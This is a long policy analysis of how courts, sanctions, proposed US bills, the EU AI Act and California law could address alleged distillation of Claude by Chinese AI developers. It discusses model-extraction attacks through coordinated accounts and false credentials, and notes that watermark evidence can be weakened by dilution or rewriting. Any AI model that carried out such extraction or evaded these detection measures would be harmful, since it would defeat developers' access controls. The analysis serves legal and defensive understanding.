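China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, may be the law that best fits the allegations. It forbids a business from using fraud or getting around technical controls to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. The claimant doesn't have to own a copyright or a trade secret.

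Chinese courts had already moved in this direction. In 2017 a Shanghai court upheld an award of about 3 million yuan against the search company Baidu, which had displayed restaurant reviews from the website Dianping. Dianping's users had written the reviews, but Baidu showed so many of them that its own users no longer needed to visit Dianping. In 2025 a Beijing court ruled for the company behind Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The company had an AI model that turned people's faces into cartoons, and a rival's app used a model with nearly the same structure and parameters. The court treated the trained model itself as an investment that competition law protects.

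The Douyin case concerned a copied model, not distillation, and the similar parameters were direct evidence of copying. No comparable evidence could exist for Kimi or Qwen. Anthropic would also have to explain how it lost business in a country where it refuses to sell, and persuade a Chinese judge to accept its logs. Still, a Chinese company that did to Alibaba what the Americans allege would probably lose in a Chinese court. China's commerce ministry said in July that the American accusations have no legal basis, which is wrong if it meant that the alleged conduct would be lawful.

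### Entity List and sanctions

The US government can act without winning any of these arguments. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when Chinese companies conduct covert distillation "that cross[es] the line into IP theft" (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). His wording does not define that line.

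The Entity List is a Commerce Department blacklist. American companies need a licence to export controlled goods, software or technology to anyone on it, and the department usually refuses. Officials from several departments can add a company by majority vote if they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. That is a much lower standard than a civil court's, and Anthropic's logs might meet it without any evidence that the developer trained on Claude. Congress has exempted these decisions from the usual kind of court challenge.

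Adding a company to the Entity List would do little to stop distillation directly. SenseTime has been on the list since 2019 and Zhipu since January 2025, yet Anthropic says both used Claude. Restrictions on chip exports don't cover a proxy service that sells Claude's answers. A listing would instead penalize a company by making hardware harder to get. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that, as of May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 75,000 advanced chips to Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and a listing would have put all of them at risk.

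Financial sanctions are more severe. The president can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and order Americans to freeze a company's property and stop dealing with it. A 2022 law also requires sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets if the theft threatens national security or the economy. To apply this law to distillation, the government would have to treat Claude's answers or reasoning as a trade secret, and would face the same difficulties as a private claimant.

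Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes the usual evidence for such measures as undisclosed records, often including classified intelligence, that hold up well in court but that the public can't judge. In 2021, however, a federal judge suspended the Pentagon's designation of Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. The designation had relied partly on an award the Chinese government gave Xiaomi's founder, and the Pentagon dropped it after the ruling. Xiaomi is now among the companies Anthropic accuses, and its earlier win gives the government a reason to prepare stronger evidence.

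Blocking sanctions would also hurt Americans. Just Security points out that they would raise hard questions for US companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. For example, it is unclear whether Cursor could keep using the Kimi K2.5 weights behind Composer 2 if the government sanctioned Moonshot.

### Bills in Congress

Two bills would create a procedure specifically for distillation, which they call a "model extraction attack". They are the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), known as the BLADE Act. Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the BLADE Act with two colleagues.

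| | House bill, as introduced in April | BLADE Act, as introduced in August |
|---|---|---|
| Who identifies the offenders | Secretary of State, within 180 days | Secretary of Commerce, within 180 days |
| Entity List | officials vote on whether to add them | Commerce must add them |
| Financial sanctions | the president may impose them | the president must impose them |
| Waiver | not needed | the president certifies to Congress that it is in the national interest |
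| Public list of attackers | yes | yes |

The two bills define the offence in almost the same way, as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to develop or improve another model, if the extractor evades access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms that forbid training on outputs. Officials may infer that purpose from circumstances such as the volume and timing of the requests, coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule.

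So officials could name a company on evidence of access and collection alone, without showing that any model had learned from the answers or improved. Neither bill sets a standard of proof or gives the accused a hearing before publication. These omissions matter more in the BLADE Act because a finding automatically leads to penalties. The Office of Senator Bill Hagerty says in *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) that the bill would "authorize" export controls and sanctions, but the text requires them unless the president issues a waiver.

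A one-word difference between the U.S. House of Representatives and Senate bills could decide whether the law covers companies that buy transcripts of a model's conversations. The House bill refers to "querying" the model, which a buyer of old transcripts hasn't done. The Senate bill uses "extraction" instead, which might cover the buyer too.

The House bill also appears to have a drafting mistake. Its Entity List vote covers only attacks that occur after the government finishes its first assessment. The assessment is due within 180 days of enactment and the vote within 210, so officials who used all the time available would vote on about 30 days of activity and on none of the campaigns already reported. The committee may have corrected this before approving the bill.

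Both definitions cover any foreigner who commits the offence, whatever their country and however few requests they make. Read literally, the BLADE Act would require sanctions on a Canadian graduate student who fine-tuned a small model on ChatGPT's answers in breach of OpenAI's terms. Americans are exempt, so neither bill would apply to xAI for its admitted distillation of OpenAI's models. The definitions also exclude open-weight models, so Moonshot's alleged use of OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b wouldn't count.

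*How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports the House bill's aim but proposes changes to protect legitimate research. The Taiwanese report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) sets out the main objections. Terms of service are private contracts that companies can rewrite at will, so they are a poor basis for federal sanctions. Critics would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and would have the government publish a summary of the evidence against each company it names. Those two changes would remove most of the problems above, and would protect the graduate student without shielding any of the developers that Anthropic describes.

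Just Security prefers the House bill's optional sanctions because the president could offer to withhold them if a developer ends its campaign, which automatic penalties wouldn't allow. It also sees value in the required assessment, which could show how much each developer depends on distillation.

Neither bill had become law by early December. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the first on 22 April. 虎嗅网 reported in July that the full House had passed it, but on 15 November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it and the government to put the accused developers on the Entity List. The best remaining chance is the annual defence bill. According to Lau and colleagues, lawmakers circulated possible additions to it in November, including provisions from the BLADE Act. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress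 ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under new Democratic majorities.

Other proposals would help companies defend themselves. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office, describes a bill that would let AI developers work together against model theft. They hesitate to do so now because competitors that share information risk breaking antitrust law. A House bill from October would have the government's standards institute work with industry to define distillation attacks, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The government has already been accusing companies of such attacks since April.

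### China's threatened countermeasures

China's commerce ministry hasn't said what its countermeasures would be, but the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets the government freeze the property of people and organisations that help carry out foreign measures it considers discriminatory. The government can also forbid Chinese companies to deal with them. The law sets no standard of evidence, and the government's decisions under it are final.

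Anthropic and OpenAI have little to lose directly, since neither sells its models in China. American chipmakers and cloud companies that do business there have more to lose. The same law lets a Chinese company sue anyone who harms it by complying with foreign sanctions. If the US government ordered American companies to stop serving Alibaba, those with offices in China could be sued there for complying, but refusing could bring penalties in the United States.

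## What can courts and regulators make a developer disclose?

An accused developer has little reason to publish its training data, so what outsiders learn will depend mostly on what the law can force it to disclose. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models there to publish the names of the models they used to generate training data. An American court can order a company to hand over the data itself. European regulators and American courts have much less power over records kept in China.

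### The EU's two documents

Article 53 of the AI Act requires a developer to prepare technical documentation and a public summary of the training content. The documentation must cover where the training data came from and how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned it. The developer must keep this documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must publish the summary by the day it puts the model on the EU market.

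These duties apply wherever the company is based, and posting weights online where Europeans can download them counts as offering the model. A company outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there who holds the documentation. A developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU from its release. The duties then pass to any company that builds the model into a product for Europeans, and that company may know very little about how the developer trained the model.

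Open-weight models get a partial exemption. If the licence is free and open-source, the developer needs neither the technical documentation nor a representative. It must still publish the summary, as the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) confirms. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Kimi K3 is close to that line. If Moonshot trained it on as much text as K2, pretraining took about

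$$6 \times (1.04\times10^{11}) \times (1.55\times10^{13}) \approx 9.7\times10^{24}\ \text{operations.}$$

Later training counts towards the total too, so K3 may well be over.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025, including DeepSeek's original R1.

### What the Commission asks about synthetic data

In the template's section on synthetic data, the Commission asks whether the developer, or anyone acting for it, used AI to create data for training the model directly on another model's outputs. The Commission specifically mentions distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning. A developer that answers yes must state the kind of data, such as text or images, name the general-purpose models it used that are on the market, and link to those models' summaries where they exist. It must also give some information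 about any other models it used. It doesn't have to state how much data each model supplied or what the data was for.

Whether a developer would have to name Claude therefore depends on how it obtained Claude's text.

| How the developer used or obtained Claude's text | Section of the template | Must it name Claude? |
|---|---|---|
| It asked Claude for answers to train on, or paid a contractor to | synthetic data | yes |
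| Claude graded answers during reinforcement learning | synthetic data | yes |
| Claude cleaned or labelled existing data | none | no |
| It bought old transcripts from a data vendor | private datasets | no |
| It downloaded a public collection of Claude's answers | public datasets | no, though it must name the collection if it is large |
| It scraped web pages that quote Claude | scraped data | no |
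| It trained on a model that had itself learned from Claude | synthetic data | no, only the intermediate model |

The exception for cleaning matters because Anthropic says Zhipu used Claude heavily for that purpose. The rule on public datasets leaves another gap, because a dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that the developer used. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion, so the developer could choose not to name a collection containing a few billion tokens of Claude's answers.

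### What developers have published

MiniMax, one of the accused developers, has filled in the template for its M3 model. In *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the company answers yes to the question about synthetic data and says the data came from its own models, "including MiniMax-M2.7". It names no American model. The document is dated 22 July 2026, seven weeks after M3 went on the EU market.

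That answer could be true even if Claude's text influenced M3. If M2.7 was trained on Claude's text and M3 on M2.7's, MiniMax would have to name only M2.7. Ko and colleagues found that M2.7's writing resembles Claude's more than GPT's or Gemini's. The next place to check would be the summary for M2.7, but MiniMax doesn't link to one.

MiniMax also wrote, under "other sources", that its suppliers produce customised synthetic data. When third parties create such data for a developer, the Commission wants the developer to report it in the synthetic-data section and name the models used. MiniMax doesn't name the models its suppliers used.

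American developers are no more forthcoming. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists the company's own GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, along with "third-party models" that it doesn't identify. If any of those are general-purpose models on the market, OpenAI should have named them. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives only types of model, such as large language models and speech-to-text models, and mentions some unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distillation, but it has answered the Commission's question less fully than MiniMax has.

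OpenAI and MiniMax use nearly identical wording to describe the websites they scraped and their use of their own models. One company probably adapted the other's text, or both worked from the same draft, so the wording is weak evidence of what either company did.

In its model card for V4, the model it released in April 2026, DeepSeek (2026) writes that its research team produced the question-and-answer pairs for the later stage of training "manually or automatically", and that a small portion may draw on user input. It doesn't mention a teacher model. Using a script to send questions to Claude would also be an automatic method, so the wording doesn't rule out training on Claude's answers.

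The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries the group has found and 46 models that it thinks should have one but don't. Neither list contains a model from Moonshot, Alibaba or Zhipu. The lab's *Minimax M3* (2026) gives MiniMax's answers on synthetic and other data a transparency score of 93%. The graders check whether a developer has answered clearly and completely, but they can't check whether the answers are true because they have no access to the training data.

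### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order corrections, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order the developer to withdraw it, though nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

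The Commission may evaluate a model if the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can then request access through the programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The Commission's draft of the detailed rules also listed model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to the law firm CMS. The training dataset isn't part of the model, so a developer could argue that these access powers don't cover it. The Commission would then have to rely on its separate power to demand information.

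The AI Office may check that a developer has filled in the template correctly, but according to the Commission's notice, it also won't check whether the developer used specific content. Leaving out a model's name is arguably a mistake in filling in the template. But proving that mistake requires finding out whether the developer trained on particular outputs, and the developer could call that a check on specific content.

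In late August the European Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in an interview that about 20 of them had to answer questions about copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). She also said that several Chinese companies had received binding requests (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026, *KI-Angriffe*). The Commission hasn't published the companies' names or answers, and it has to keep trade secrets confidential, so the public might not find out even if a company admitted training on a closed American model.

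### California's disclosure law

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since 2022 that people in California can use, including foreign ones. Developers must post a summary of their datasets that includes the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. They must also state whether they used synthetic data, but they don't have to name the model that generated it, so Moonshot could meet this requirement just by answering yes.

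The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law on unfair business practices. Tyler Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* argues that Anthropic and its peers aren't taking the law seriously, and says Anthropic's disclosure looks as if Claude wrote it. Musk's xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

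The TRAIN Act, a federal bill reintroduced in 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records. It would probably not help Anthropic, which has no copyright in most of Claude's answers.

### Evidence in an American lawsuit

An American civil suit can reveal far more than any of these summaries. If a company's claim survives an early challenge, the case moves to discovery, where each side must give the other the documents it asks for, provided they are relevant and the burden of producing them is proportionate. Experts can inspect and test computer systems as well as read files, and the judge can restrict the most sensitive material to outside lawyers and experts.

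In The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training datasets on computers that OpenAI controlled. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of the search results, after the experts and lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching. A year later a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with the users' identities removed, so that the experts could look for copied articles.

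Discovery can also reveal facts that a company would not put in a public summary. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, it showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books.

If Anthropic sued Moonshot, it could ask for the datasets used to fine-tune K3, the programs that collected them, saved checkpoints and staff messages about Claude. Its experts could then search the datasets for answers that Claude had sent to the suspected accounts. A match would be much stronger evidence than any statistical test on the finished model. Moonshot would have the same rights, so it could demand Anthropic's logs and the method Anthropic used to attribute the accounts. Having to disclose these might deter Anthropic from suing.

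Some of the useful records may already be in the United States. American companies that host models, route requests or process payments must answer a subpoena even if nobody has sued them. Their files could show who paid for an account, but would show much less about what happened in training.

### Why the evidence may stay in China

A court first needs jurisdiction, which requires some connection between the defendant and the place where the court sits. A developer clearly has that connection if it sells its service to Americans or agreed to California's courts by accepting Anthropic's terms. A developer that only posts weights online has a better chance of getting the case dismissed. The plaintiff must also formally deliver the lawsuit to the defendant. For a company in China, this usually means going through a Chinese government office, which can take a year or more.

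China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without the government's approval. A plaintiff can request the data through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty for obtaining evidence abroad. But China agrees to hand over only documents that the request lists clearly and that are directly and closely connected to the case. Anthropic would be unable to list Moonshot's datasets because it doesn't know what they are.

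American judges can also order a foreign company to produce documents directly, even if its own country's law forbids it. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that they don't have to use the treaty first. In 2019 an appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against Chinese banks that had refused to turn over records about a company suspected of helping North Korea. If a party to a civil suit refuses, the judge can treat the disputed facts as proved or rule against that party, so Anthropic could win without anyone learning what was in K3's training data.

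Suing in China would avoid the problem of moving data across the border. Chinese courts have no equivalent of American discovery, but a judge can order a party to produce a particular document. If the party refuses, the judge can assume that the document supports the other side.

European regulators may face the same obstacle, since a Chinese developer could say that Chinese law forbids it to answer the Commission. Much depends on where the records are. MiniMax lists Nanonoble Pte. Ltd. as M3's provider. "Pte. Ltd." is a suffix used in Singapore, and China's law wouldn't block the disclosure of data stored only there.

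### What buyers can demand

A large customer can demand more disclosure than the law requires, because a developer that wants the contract has to accept its terms. The customer could require a list of every model that generated, graded or cleaned the training data, including those the EU template leaves out. It could also require a warranty that the developer broke no terms of service to get the data, a right to have an auditor check this, and compensation if the warranty is false. The EU's model contract clauses for public purchases of high-risk AI already provide for audits.

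A false warranty is riskier for a developer when it is made to the US government. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly gets paid because of a false statement can owe three times the government's loss, and a person who exposes it can receive up to 30% of the money recovered. Employees who know where the training data came from would have a strong reason to speak up, at least if they lived beyond the reach of the Chinese authorities.

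Governments more often choose which AI to buy by the developer's nationality. An American defence law passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. Such a ban is simple to apply but reveals nothing about training data.

A buyer also cannot negotiate terms for weights it downloads for free. DeepSeek released V4 under the MIT licence, which provides the model "as is", without any warranty. An American company that hosts V4 could offer its own warranty, but it would have no way to check that what it promised was true.

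### From a suspicion to a finding

Suppose a Chinese developer puts an open-weight model on the EU market in early 2027. The model's public summary lists only the developer's own earlier model as a source of synthetic data, but the developer also trained the new model on answers it had collected from Claude. An investigation might go as follows.

1. A European software company that has built a product on the model notices that it sometimes uses Claude's technical names, and complains to the Commission. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that only companies that build on a model can use this complaints procedure, so Anthropic could send its evidence but couldn't lodge a formal complaint as a rival. An employee of the developer could also report it anonymously. The investigation fails here if nobody comes forward or the AI Office thinks the evidence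 is too weak.
2. The AI Office asks the developer for a list of its fine-tuning datasets and the models that generated them. The open-source exemption may excuse the developer from keeping technical documentation. But the Commission can also request "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*. The developer might cite Chinese law and refuse, or send a false list. It could be fined for either, but the AI Office may have no way to tell that the list is false.
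3. The Commission appoints independent experts to evaluate the model. They download the weights and, with a key supplied by Anthropic, look for traces of Claude's watermark. The test could miss them if dilution or rewriting had weakened the mark.
4. The experts find the watermark, with a p-value of 0.0001. This is good evidence that the model learned from Claude's text, but the summary could still be accurate, because the developer doesn't have to name Claude if it scraped the text from web pages or bought it from a vendor. To show that the developer collected the answers itself, the Commission needs Anthropic's logs, evidence of who controlled the accounts, and a test for the particular answers those accounts received. If the accounts belonged to an independent reseller, the case may end there.
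5. The Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer can see the file and reply, under rules described in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Anthropic would have to accept that an accused competitor might learn how it detects distillation. If the Commission still concludes that the developer left Claude out of its summary, it can order a correction and impose a fine, and the developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

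In this case, the developer's offence would be filing an incomplete summary, not distilling Claude. Naming Claude in the form would have satisfied this part of the AI Act and given Anthropic a public admission to use in court.
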